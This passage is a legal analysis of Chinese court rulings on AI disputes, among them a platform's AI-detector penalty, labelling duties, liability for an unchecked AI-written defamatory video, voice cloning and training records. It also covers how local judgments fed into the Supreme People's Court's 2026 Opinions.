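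The platform also argued that it did not have to explain its methods to users because they were technical secrets. In a new summary of the case in November 2026, the court said that a platform cannot refuse an explanation merely by invoking trade secrets. It must describe how the algorithm works, and how it corrects mistakes, in terms that users can understand. The court found that the platform had punished Tang without a factual basis, and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The court did not find that Tang had written the answer unaided.

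China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright and Personality Rights* interprets the ruling as applying particularly when it is unreasonable to expect evidence of how someone created the content. If so, a novelist or illustrator whose work is flagged by an AI detector will probably still have to provide drafts first.

The court requires platforms to give a "moderate" explanation but does not say how much is enough. A platform could describe its detector in plain language and still be wrong about the post, so a description alone should not satisfy a judge. The detector's error rate on texts of similar length would be more useful, and disclosing it would give little help to people trying to evade detection. The court's criticism of the reviewers' standard suggests that it considers both whether a method works and whether users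 can understand it.

### What the Labelling Measures would have changed

Under the Labelling Measures, Tang's answer would at most have counted as suspected AI content, since text typed into a box carries no file metadata and Tang had not declared using AI. A "suspected" notice shows readers that the platform may be wrong. The platform went well beyond such a notice when it hid the answer and silenced Tang, and its power to do so came from its contract.

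The Measures encourage platforms to use detectors but give little help to users whom a detector wrongly flags. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article on labelling duties, counts the lack of rules on remedies as one of the Measures' defects and calls for principles on handling wrong labels. The Tang ruling partly fills this gap for users who can sue under a contract.

Because the claim was in contract, the court did not have to decide whether an AI detector is a recommendation algorithm or whether a hidden answer and a one-day ban affect a user's rights "greatly". It would have had to decide both to apply the older duty to explain in Article 17 of the Algorithm Provisions. The Supreme People's Court has since adopted a related rule for AI disputes generally. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) explains that if a party holds evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, a court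 may accept the other side's account of what the evidence would show.

China National Radio's *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”* (2026) reports that the Beijing Internet Court received 311 disputes over platform penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. These figures cover every kind of penalty, and nothing suggests that AI labels account for much of the growth. The court applied the reasoning in Tang to a shopping platform that had ranked products with its own data model and deducted money from a merchant. The platform could not explain how the model's results led to the penalty.

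Platforms often win when they bring evidence. The court upheld a permanent ban on product promotion for a livestreamer who kept advertising probiotics and tea as treatments for autism and tinnitus after several warnings. It also upheld a ban on a clothing seller who repeatedly passed off recordings as live broadcasts. There are also good reasons not to shift the burden of proof to platforms in every case. One merchant challenging a penalty submitted 70 false invoices and a forged purchase contract, and the court fined its legal representative.

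The court has also suggested how platforms could avoid such lawsuits. In *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), its vice-president, Zhao Changxin, told the state broadcaster's Voice of China that platforms should consult the public on new rules, give reasons for penalties and review complaints promptly. The court also recommends graduated penalties, starting with a warning. Tang's platform would have had an easier case if it had added a notice to the answer and asked Tang about it first.

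### Does a missing label make a user liable?

Ordinary users have also been sued. In one case, Sun used AI to turn the profile photo of Cheng, a fellow member of a photography chat group, into revealing cartoon images. Sun posted one to the group and sent Cheng others privately, some with distorted bodies. The court found that Sun had infringed Cheng's likeness, reputation and dignity. In its comment on the case, the court told users of generative AI to respect social morality and others' lawful rights and not to endanger anyone's physical or mental health. This advice closely follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures, although the court does not mention the article.

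The case the court publicised in March 2026 concerned a video about a livestreamer's death. According to the video, the streamer had relied on pills and alcohol, worked 15 hours a day and kept going under pressure from "the team" after a doctor advised rest. The streamer's agency sued the person who posted the video for an apology and 30,000 yuan.

The defendant submitted a screen recording to show that an AI system had written the script. In the recording, the defendant asked for a script about the death that encouraged people to look after their health, then asked for details from online reports. The system searched several platforms and revised the text, which the defendant used to make the video. The defendant meant this to show that the claims had a basis in published articles, but had named no source, had not checked whether the articles were reliable and could not prove the claims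 about the agency. The court treated viewers' criticism of the agency in the comments as harm to its reputation. It ordered an apology and some compensation, and the judgment is final.

China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the defendant also failed to label the content as AI-generated, in violation of existing rules. The court's summary does not mention a label and bases liability on the failure to check the claims, so the missing label was probably a secondary point at most.

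It is also doubtful that the labelling duty applied. The court lost jurisdiction over new ordinary reputation claims in November 2025, two months after the Labelling Measures took effect. If the agency's claim was an ordinary one, the defendant could have breached the Measures only by posting the video in those two months. And it is unclear whether users must declare a video they record themselves from an AI-written script.

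Even if the labelling duty applied, the claims would still have been false with a label. A label might have made some viewers more sceptical, but the agency would have had to show that fewer people would have believed the story. The missing labels on the Ultraman pictures raised the same difficulty. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* argues that it is hard to connect a breach of the labelling duty with an infringement, and warns against extending liability for missing labels too far. The duty to check facts is much more closely connected to the harm, because a user who found no support for the claims could have left them out. In the Hangzhou hallucination case, the provider escaped liability partly because it had warned users to check its answers. Someone who publishes an unchecked answer may therefore have to bear the loss alone.

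A missing label is better evidence when the harm comes from people mistaking something fake for real, as with an invented celebrity endorsement, but even then adding a label may not help much. In October 2026 the actress Wu Yue complained that an online account was using AI copies of her face and voice to sell a skincare product. The state broadcaster CCTV, in *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026), counted 16,492 sales of the product, although the video carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content. The notice did not give the seller permission to use Wu's face. In a campaign against fake personas in short videos, launched on 30 September 2026, the government likewise tells platforms not to relax their checks just because a video has an AI label.

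## How local judgments became national guidance

Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's judgments. When the Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that a company needs a voice actor's own consent to clone the actor's voice, the ruling bound only the parties. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave every court in China almost the same rule, in a 24-article policy document on AI disputes (the SPC Opinions). A trial court's ruling usually influences national guidance because courts publish it, higher courts select it, and the officials drafting the guidance then read it.

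### Typical cases and the case database

A court turns a judgment into a typical case by summarizing the facts and the result and usually adding a comment on why the case matters. The Beijing Internet Court's collection of 10 September 2025 contains eight AI cases, beginning with *Li v. Liu*. A judgment has to keep to the dispute, but a court can use the comment to address people who were not in the case. The Beijing court could therefore tell all users of generative AI to respect other people's rights.

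A case carries more weight when a higher body selects it. The Supreme People's Court has included two of the Beijing court's rulings, on the AI companion and the cloned voice, in its own collections. Judges elsewhere may still decide differently, but they will know that the country's highest court approves of the results and that appeal judges probably know this too.

Bodies other than courts also select cases. The Supreme People's Court issues some collections jointly with regulators, a practice that Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, describes as a recent policy trend. In Beijing, the city Party committee's office for overseeing legal affairs compiled *科技法治典型案例集*, a book of 46 cases on technology and law. The city's high court, prosecutors and market regulator supported the search for cases, and the book covers both court judgments and administrative enforcement.

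The Supreme People's Court also runs a national case database and expects judges to search it for similar cases before deciding. Judges may draw on an entry in their reasoning but cannot use it as the legal basis of a judgment. A companion service, the Court Answers Platform, gives judges answers to legal questions. The SPC Opinions used material from both.

### Drafting the Opinions

The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025. Its newspaper, People's Court Daily (2026), reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that the group reviewed the AI questions judges most often asked on the platform, the rulings in the case database, and foreign laws and judgments. The group then consulted local courts, industry, academics and government departments. Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) adds that the drafters did not consult the general public.

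On 20 April 2026, China's supreme court announced that it was drafting guidelines on AI disputes, as Cao (2026) reported in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*.

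The official accounts do not name the departments. Supreme People's Court Monitor infers from the government's annual intellectual property plans that the departments probably included the Party's propaganda department, the industry ministry, the market regulator, the patent office and the Party's cyberspace commission. The CAC, the main author of China's AI rules, is the commission's office, so it probably had a chance to comment on how courts should handle AI disputes.

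The draft then went to the court's judicial committee, its highest body for deciding questions of law. The committee broadly approved it but asked for changes. The drafters added protection for dead people "revived" with AI, an article on crime, and a duty on judges to help the parties produce evidence on disputed facts. The Opinions took effect on 7 September 2026.

They are neither legislation nor judicial interpretations, in which the Supreme People's Court sets out how courts must apply a statute. An interpretation is meant to last and takes a long time to draft, and Supreme People's Court Monitor gives this as the reason for choosing a policy document. A commission of the national legislature also reviews interpretations and may require amendments, as the same blog explains in *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*.

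Unlike an interpretation, the Opinions cannot serve as the legal basis of a civil judgment. One member of the judicial committee called them a "normative document", so judges can use them only to support their reasoning, as with a CAC rule. In practice the Opinions will probably influence judges more than a CAC rule does, because they come from the judges' own highest court. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer, similarly writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions do not create new law but have "significant practical authority".

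### The Opinions beside the earlier rulings

| Issue | Earlier ruling | SPC Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Beijing: the speaker must consent, whoever owns the recording | Art. 4: training on a voice without the speaker's consent to produce a recognisable copy is an infringement |
| Standard of liability | Hangzhou: fault, not product liability, for a chatbot's false answer | Art. 3: fault, unless a statute provides otherwise |
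| Complaints to providers | Guangzhou: the lack of a complaint channel was a failure of care in a copyright case | Art. 7: a provider is liable for harm to personality rights if it does not act promptly after notice |
| Harmful prompting | Beijing: a user who made degrading pictures of a chat-group member was liable | Art. 7: a user who maliciously induces infringing output is liable |
| Evidence about the system | Beijing: a platform had to prove or explain its AI detector's finding | Art. 12: a developer who denies copyright infringement must produce training records |

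The rule on voices is the clearest borrowing from the Beijing court. Article 4 lists timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation, the features the court used to decide whether listeners could recognise the actor. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) also mentions that ruling when explaining the new rule. However, Article 4 requires only that the voice be recognisable, and omits the court's test of whether the public or people in the relevant field could recognise the speaker. The omission could matter to a narrator whose voice colleagues would recognise at once but most listeners would not.

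Article 4 likewise protects a person's face only if the digital likeness is recognisable. This fits the Beijing court's decision that a face-swap template showing someone else's face did not infringe the original performer's likeness. The performer won on personal information instead, an area where the Opinions are more favourable to AI companies. Under Article 6, a developer who trains a model on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe anyone's rights if the use is reasonable in scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on the person's rights still need consent where the law requires it.

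Article 6 does not cover the face-swap app, which made templates rather than training a model. But the article helps explain the Interim Measures' rule on personal information in training data, because it gives courts guidance on when public information will usually be safe to use. To decide what is reasonable, a judge considers how necessary the information is to the model, how sensitive it is, and what uses the person could have expected when making it public.

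The Supreme People's Court reached the same result on fault as the Hangzhou court did in the hallucination case, but Article 3 relies only on the Civil Code, not on the wording of the Interim Measures. Sun Haoliang's Legal Daily article *规则转译* (2026) explains that a self-driving car falls under product liability because it can injure people directly, whereas generative AI mainly produces digital information.

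The Supreme People's Court says judges assessing fault should consider factors including the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the risks, the precautions the company took and could technically have taken, and how far a user could foresee and control the harm. The list does not mention compliance with the CAC's rules, and the preamble to the Opinions names eight statutes but no departmental rule. Because the list is open-ended, a judge can still treat the lack of a complaint channel as a failure to take a precaution. But a company that has only filed its algorithm and completed its paperwork gets little help from the wording.

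Article 7 changes providers' position more. If a chatbot generates a defamatory story, the person harmed can send the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider becomes liable if it does not then promptly take steps such as stopping the content. The drafters based this rule on the safe harbour for online platforms because they thought a chatbot's infringements resembled ordinary online ones closely enough. That view is disputable, since a chatbot composes the text itself rather than hosting what other people write.

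The judicial committee said that courts may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code when a provider has received no notice. That article makes a service provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did nothing. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule because the infringement is too obvious to miss. It would matter in a case like that of the AI companion app, whose operator had organised users' uploads of a celebrity's pictures and would almost certainly have known about them without a notice.

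The notice procedure in Article 7 covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, so it does not overrule the Guangzhou court's Ultraman judgment. Copyright falls under Article 12, which ties each party's liability to its control over the system and its duty of care. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (China Youth Daily, 2026) reports that courts consider the technology and business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, and the parties' precautions and earnings. These factors are closer to the Hangzhou court's reasoning about a platform for sharing Ultraman models than to the Guangzhou court's finding of three breaches of the AI rules. A missing "AI-generated" label would probably carry less weight under them.

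Article 12 also makes users easier to sue for copyright infringement. A user infringes if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar, unless an exception such as fair use applies. Someone who types "Ultraman" into a prompt, for example, clearly knows of the character. The Guangzhou court had held the website responsible for the copying in a case where no user was a party. Under the Opinions, a claimant could sue both the website and the user.

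Article 7's rule on malicious prompting would not apply to the defendant in the Beijing livestreamer case, who asked an AI system for a script and published its unsupported claims. That defendant was careless rather than malicious, so a court would have to use the ordinary fault rule in Article 3.

The duty to produce training records goes furthest beyond the earlier rulings. A copyright owner must first show that the developer's system generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must give evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model runs. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called this the most groundbreaking point in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (Yicai, 2026). The Beijing court had used similar logic on a smaller scale when it made a platform justify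 its AI detector, because only the platform knew how the detector worked.

The duty falls on developers, so it would not have applied to the Ultraman website, which rented another company's model. A claimant who wants training records will have a strong reason to sue the developer as well.

### Copyright, the rule the top court left out

*Li v. Liu* is probably the best known of the Beijing court's AI rulings, but the Supreme People's Court did not adopt its rule that a user can own the copyright in a generated picture. Courts had already made such claims harder to prove. In *Li v. Liu*, the judges accepted that Li had made the picture independently, since there was no evidence to the contrary and Li could show them the prompts and settings. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court refused protection to a claimant who had no original records of the creative process. The Guangzhou Internet Court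 refused protection for the same reason in a case that became public in June 2026.

These refusals are consistent with *Li v. Liu*. If copyright depends on a person's choices, the person claiming it should have to prove those choices. But the requirement favours people who work as Li did, with open-source software that keeps the settings and can often recreate a picture from them. Someone who uses an online generator may have no access to the random seed and may get a different picture when they reuse the same prompt. It is sensible to save every prompt and draft, but few people do so for a picture they made quickly.

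According to Yicai, the drafters wrote in their official commentary that judges and scholars disagree about whether AI output can qualify for copyright, and that no country has yet set a precedent for regulating the question. The second claim is too strong, since Britain's 1988 copyright act contained a provision on computer-generated works, though Parliament wrote it long before modern image generators.

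The Supreme People's Court was less cautious about patents. Under the Opinions, a person who uses AI to make an invention is the inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. The Beijing court similarly looked for the human contribution to the picture and gave the right to whoever made it. Courts can therefore assess human input into AI-assisted work, so the greater caution about copyright must have another reason. Perhaps it is that copyright arises automatically and could cover millions of pictures a day, while an examiner reviews a patent before it is granted.

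The Opinions also leave open whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Supporters of allowing this told the drafters that training resembles human learning and usually does not reproduce the works, and that a developer could not realistically get a licence from every owner. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the fair use provisions in the Copyright Law do not cover training.

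This gap makes the duty to produce training records awkward for developers. A developer might use its records to show that it never trained on the claimant's work. But if it did train on the work, it must hand over evidence of conduct that a court might find unlawful. Some developers will presumably prefer to settle.

For now, the drafters plan to guide lower courts on both questions through reference cases and the Court Answers Platform. The Beijing Internet Court will play a smaller part in this than its early ruling might suggest, because new online copyright disputes now normally start in other courts.

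### Are the courts making rules?

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, sees the Opinions as filling a gap in how courts handle harm from AI. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), an article in Guangming Daily, Fang writes that regulators issued rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but victims still struggled to hold anyone responsible because courts lacked clear rules for deciding their cases. On this account, judges have been writing the civil liability rules in China's AI regulation. Fang also thinks their work is unfinished, because the Opinions are still hard to apply when measuring fault or deciding how far the exemptions for open-source and closed models extend.

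Sun disagrees that the rules are new, arguing that the Supreme People's Court "translated" existing statutes for new situations by adapting them and filling procedural gaps, without building a separate system. The court similarly describes its work as making full use of current law.

Sun's description fits most of the provisions that have a counterpart in the earlier rulings. The Civil Code already made fault the default basis for liability and extended the protection of likeness to voices, so the Beijing and Supreme courts were working out details. The description is less convincing for training records. A standing duty on one industry to document its products in court goes further than holding withheld evidence against a party. It is close to a new rule, and would readily be called regulation if the CAC had issued it.

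A third explanation is that the courts are carrying out Party and industrial policy. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor attributes the Opinions to both political and practical reasons, including Xi Jinping's statements on AI and the current five-year plan. It also surmises that the court timed the release to coincide with Xi's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. The Supreme People's Court itself lists carrying out the Party leadership's decisions first among its considerations.

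The reasons given for some rules reflect industrial policy. According to People's Daily, the fault standard is meant to keep a young industry from bearing too much liability. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, told CCTV's *新闻1+1* (2026) that the most contested issue in the drafting was whether new rules would hold back technology and industry. Shen cited the treatment of free open-source software as an example of encouraging innovation. A developer who publishes code modules free of charge and explains their functions and risks may escape liability when someone else uses them to infringe.

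But policy explains less than it first appears to. The fault standard would have applied even if no one had wanted to help AI companies, and the open-source exemption can also be justified by the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what they control. Members of the judicial committee also wanted to restrain developers' "impulse for profit" and insisted that companies could not take the gains without the responsibility. Policy probably influenced which subjects the court took up, and how soon, more than it influences who wins a typical case. "Applying existing law" is still the best general description of what the court did, though the training-records duty is the main exception.

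The courts' closeness to regulators raises a separate concern. Sarah Zhao reports that the Opinions call for coordination among courts, cyberspace and market regulators, police and prosecutors. Ma Chao, an administrative law scholar whose work is summarised by Supreme People's Court Monitor, argues that such cooperation lacks full procedural rules and outside oversight, and raises doubts about judges' neutrality. Ma was writing about suits against government agencies, not AI disputes, so the concern applies most directly when a company challenges a CAC penalty in the Beijing Internet Court. The judges would then be reviewing a regulator that their superiors had asked them to coordinate with.

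The danger is subtler in private lawsuits, where a judge might accept a regulator's approval of a system as proof that the company was careful. The Hangzhou court came close to this when it counted a chatbot provider's security filings in the provider's favour. The Beijing court, however, refused to treat a platform's algorithm filing as evidence that its AI detector was right about a post. The Supreme People's Court could also have reduced suspicion about its own drafting by publishing the comments it received from government departments.
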